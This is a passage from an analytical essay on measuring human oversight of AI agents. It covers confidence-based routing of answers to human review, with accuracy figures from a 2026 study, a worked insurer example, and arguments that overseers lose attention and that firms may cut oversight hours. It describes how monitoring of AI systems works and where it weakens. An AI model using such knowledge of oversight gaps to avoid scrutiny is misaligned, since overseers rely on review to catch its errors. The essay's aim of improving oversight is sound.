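The survey measures how much oversight the agent receives. It can't show whether 93 hours is too much or too little, because that depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many errors the insurer will accept and how well people catch them.

It also depends on whether anyone can tell which cases to check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence rating. The researchers, mostly at Scale AI, assumed that a person would review every answer rated below a certain level. They chose that level for each system using half the cases, then tested it on the other half. They aimed to show, with 95 percent confidence,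 that at least 76 percent of the final answers would be right.

Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on their own:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the answers nobody reviewed | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two models differed by 0.3 points in accuracy but by almost ten points in the share of answers reviewed. Sonnet 5 was more likely to be unsure when it was wrong, so more of its mistakes went to a person. Accuracy after review is a weighted average of the accuracy of unreviewed and reviewed answers. For Sonnet 5, nobody reviewed 70.4 percent of the answers, and about 84 percent of those were right, compared with 90 percent of the rest after review.

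That 90 percent is an assumption, since no one reviewed the answers. It matters more for GPT-5.4, which would meet the target only if reviewers were right at least 80.5 percent of the time, than for Sonnet 5, which would still meet it if they were right 68 percent of the time. The comparison also depends on the target. Some systems use only a few levels of confidence, so the nearest available cut-off may send far more answers to review than necessary. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its mistakes, yet 62 percent of its answers needed review, compared with 34 percent of MiniMax's. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues prefer to compare systems over a range of targets.

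The result is also a share of cases, not a number of hours. If every review took 12 minutes, 1,000 cases would need 78 hours of review with GPT-5.4 and 59 with Sonnet 5. But the answers a system is unsure of may take the longest to check.

The insurer could make a similar calculation. Suppose its agent matches 2,000 invoices a week and gets 5 percent wrong, a check takes three minutes, and clerks fix 90 percent of the errors in the matches they check. The insurer wants no more than 2 percent of the final matches to be wrong. If clerks check matches at random, they need to check two-thirds of them, which takes 67 hours a week. If instead the agent's 30 percent least confident matches contain 80 percent of its errors, checking only those takes 30 hours and leaves 1.4 percent of the final matches wrong. If a survey found that clerks spent 50 hours a week checking, that would be too little with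 random checks but more than they need if they check the least confident matches first.

### The case against counting the hours

Even an accurate count of hours may not show how good the oversight is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't ensure reliable oversight. They say that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, lose track of what the agent is doing, and, as they do less of the work themselves, lose the skill to notice when it goes wrong. If that is right, a clerk may oversee the agent less well in the third year than in the first month. A rise in hours could then mean either that oversight was improving or that tired people were working more slowly and overseeing badly.

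This is a strong reason not to use hours as a measure of safety, but a weaker reason not to count them. A time diary counts an hour with a distracted parent the same as an hour with an attentive one, but researchers can still use it to find out who does the work and what else those people could have done. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose also depend on knowing the hours. They want employers to rotate overseers before their attention fails, which is difficult without knowing how long each person has been overseeing. Alongside the hours, the insurer could publish the share of planted errors that clerks missed.

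A survey of AI oversight would also go out of date faster than a survey of housework. Cooking and cleaning have remained common tasks, but reading every line an agent writes may be common one year and rare the next. If other agents take over the checking, clerks may spend their time reading those agents' summaries, which could count as either watching or checking. Each change to the list of activities could make the figures jump for reasons unrelated to people's work, as the new childcare question did in the United States.

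Defining the codes by what the person does, rather than by the product they use, would help, because people will probably still read, answer, correct and wait whatever the agent looks like. When the list of codes has to change, the researchers could use the old and new versions side by side for one round to measure how much the change shifts the results. Even so, a ten-year series on oversight would be much less reliable than one on cooking, so the survey is better suited to comparing deployments in the same year.

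The hardest objection to answer is that firms might use the results to cut oversight. At full weight, the insurer's oversight costs €13,520 a week, and the easiest way to save money is to cut the €9,800 that pays for hours in which nothing happened. But those hours allow somebody to stop the agent at three in the morning. If competitors publish their figures too, the firm with the fewest hours will look the most efficient, whether or not its system needs less oversight.

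One reply is that firms can cut oversight without a survey, and more easily when no one outside can see it. If an insurer's on-call hours fell from 245 to 120 after it stopped covering nights, a regulator who had both figures could ask why. But this check works only if someone examines the figures and they come with error rates. Otherwise, a public ranking of firms by oversight hours would probably do more harm than good. A statistical office could instead publish industry averages, as it does with most business surveys, and give each firm's figures only to its regulator.
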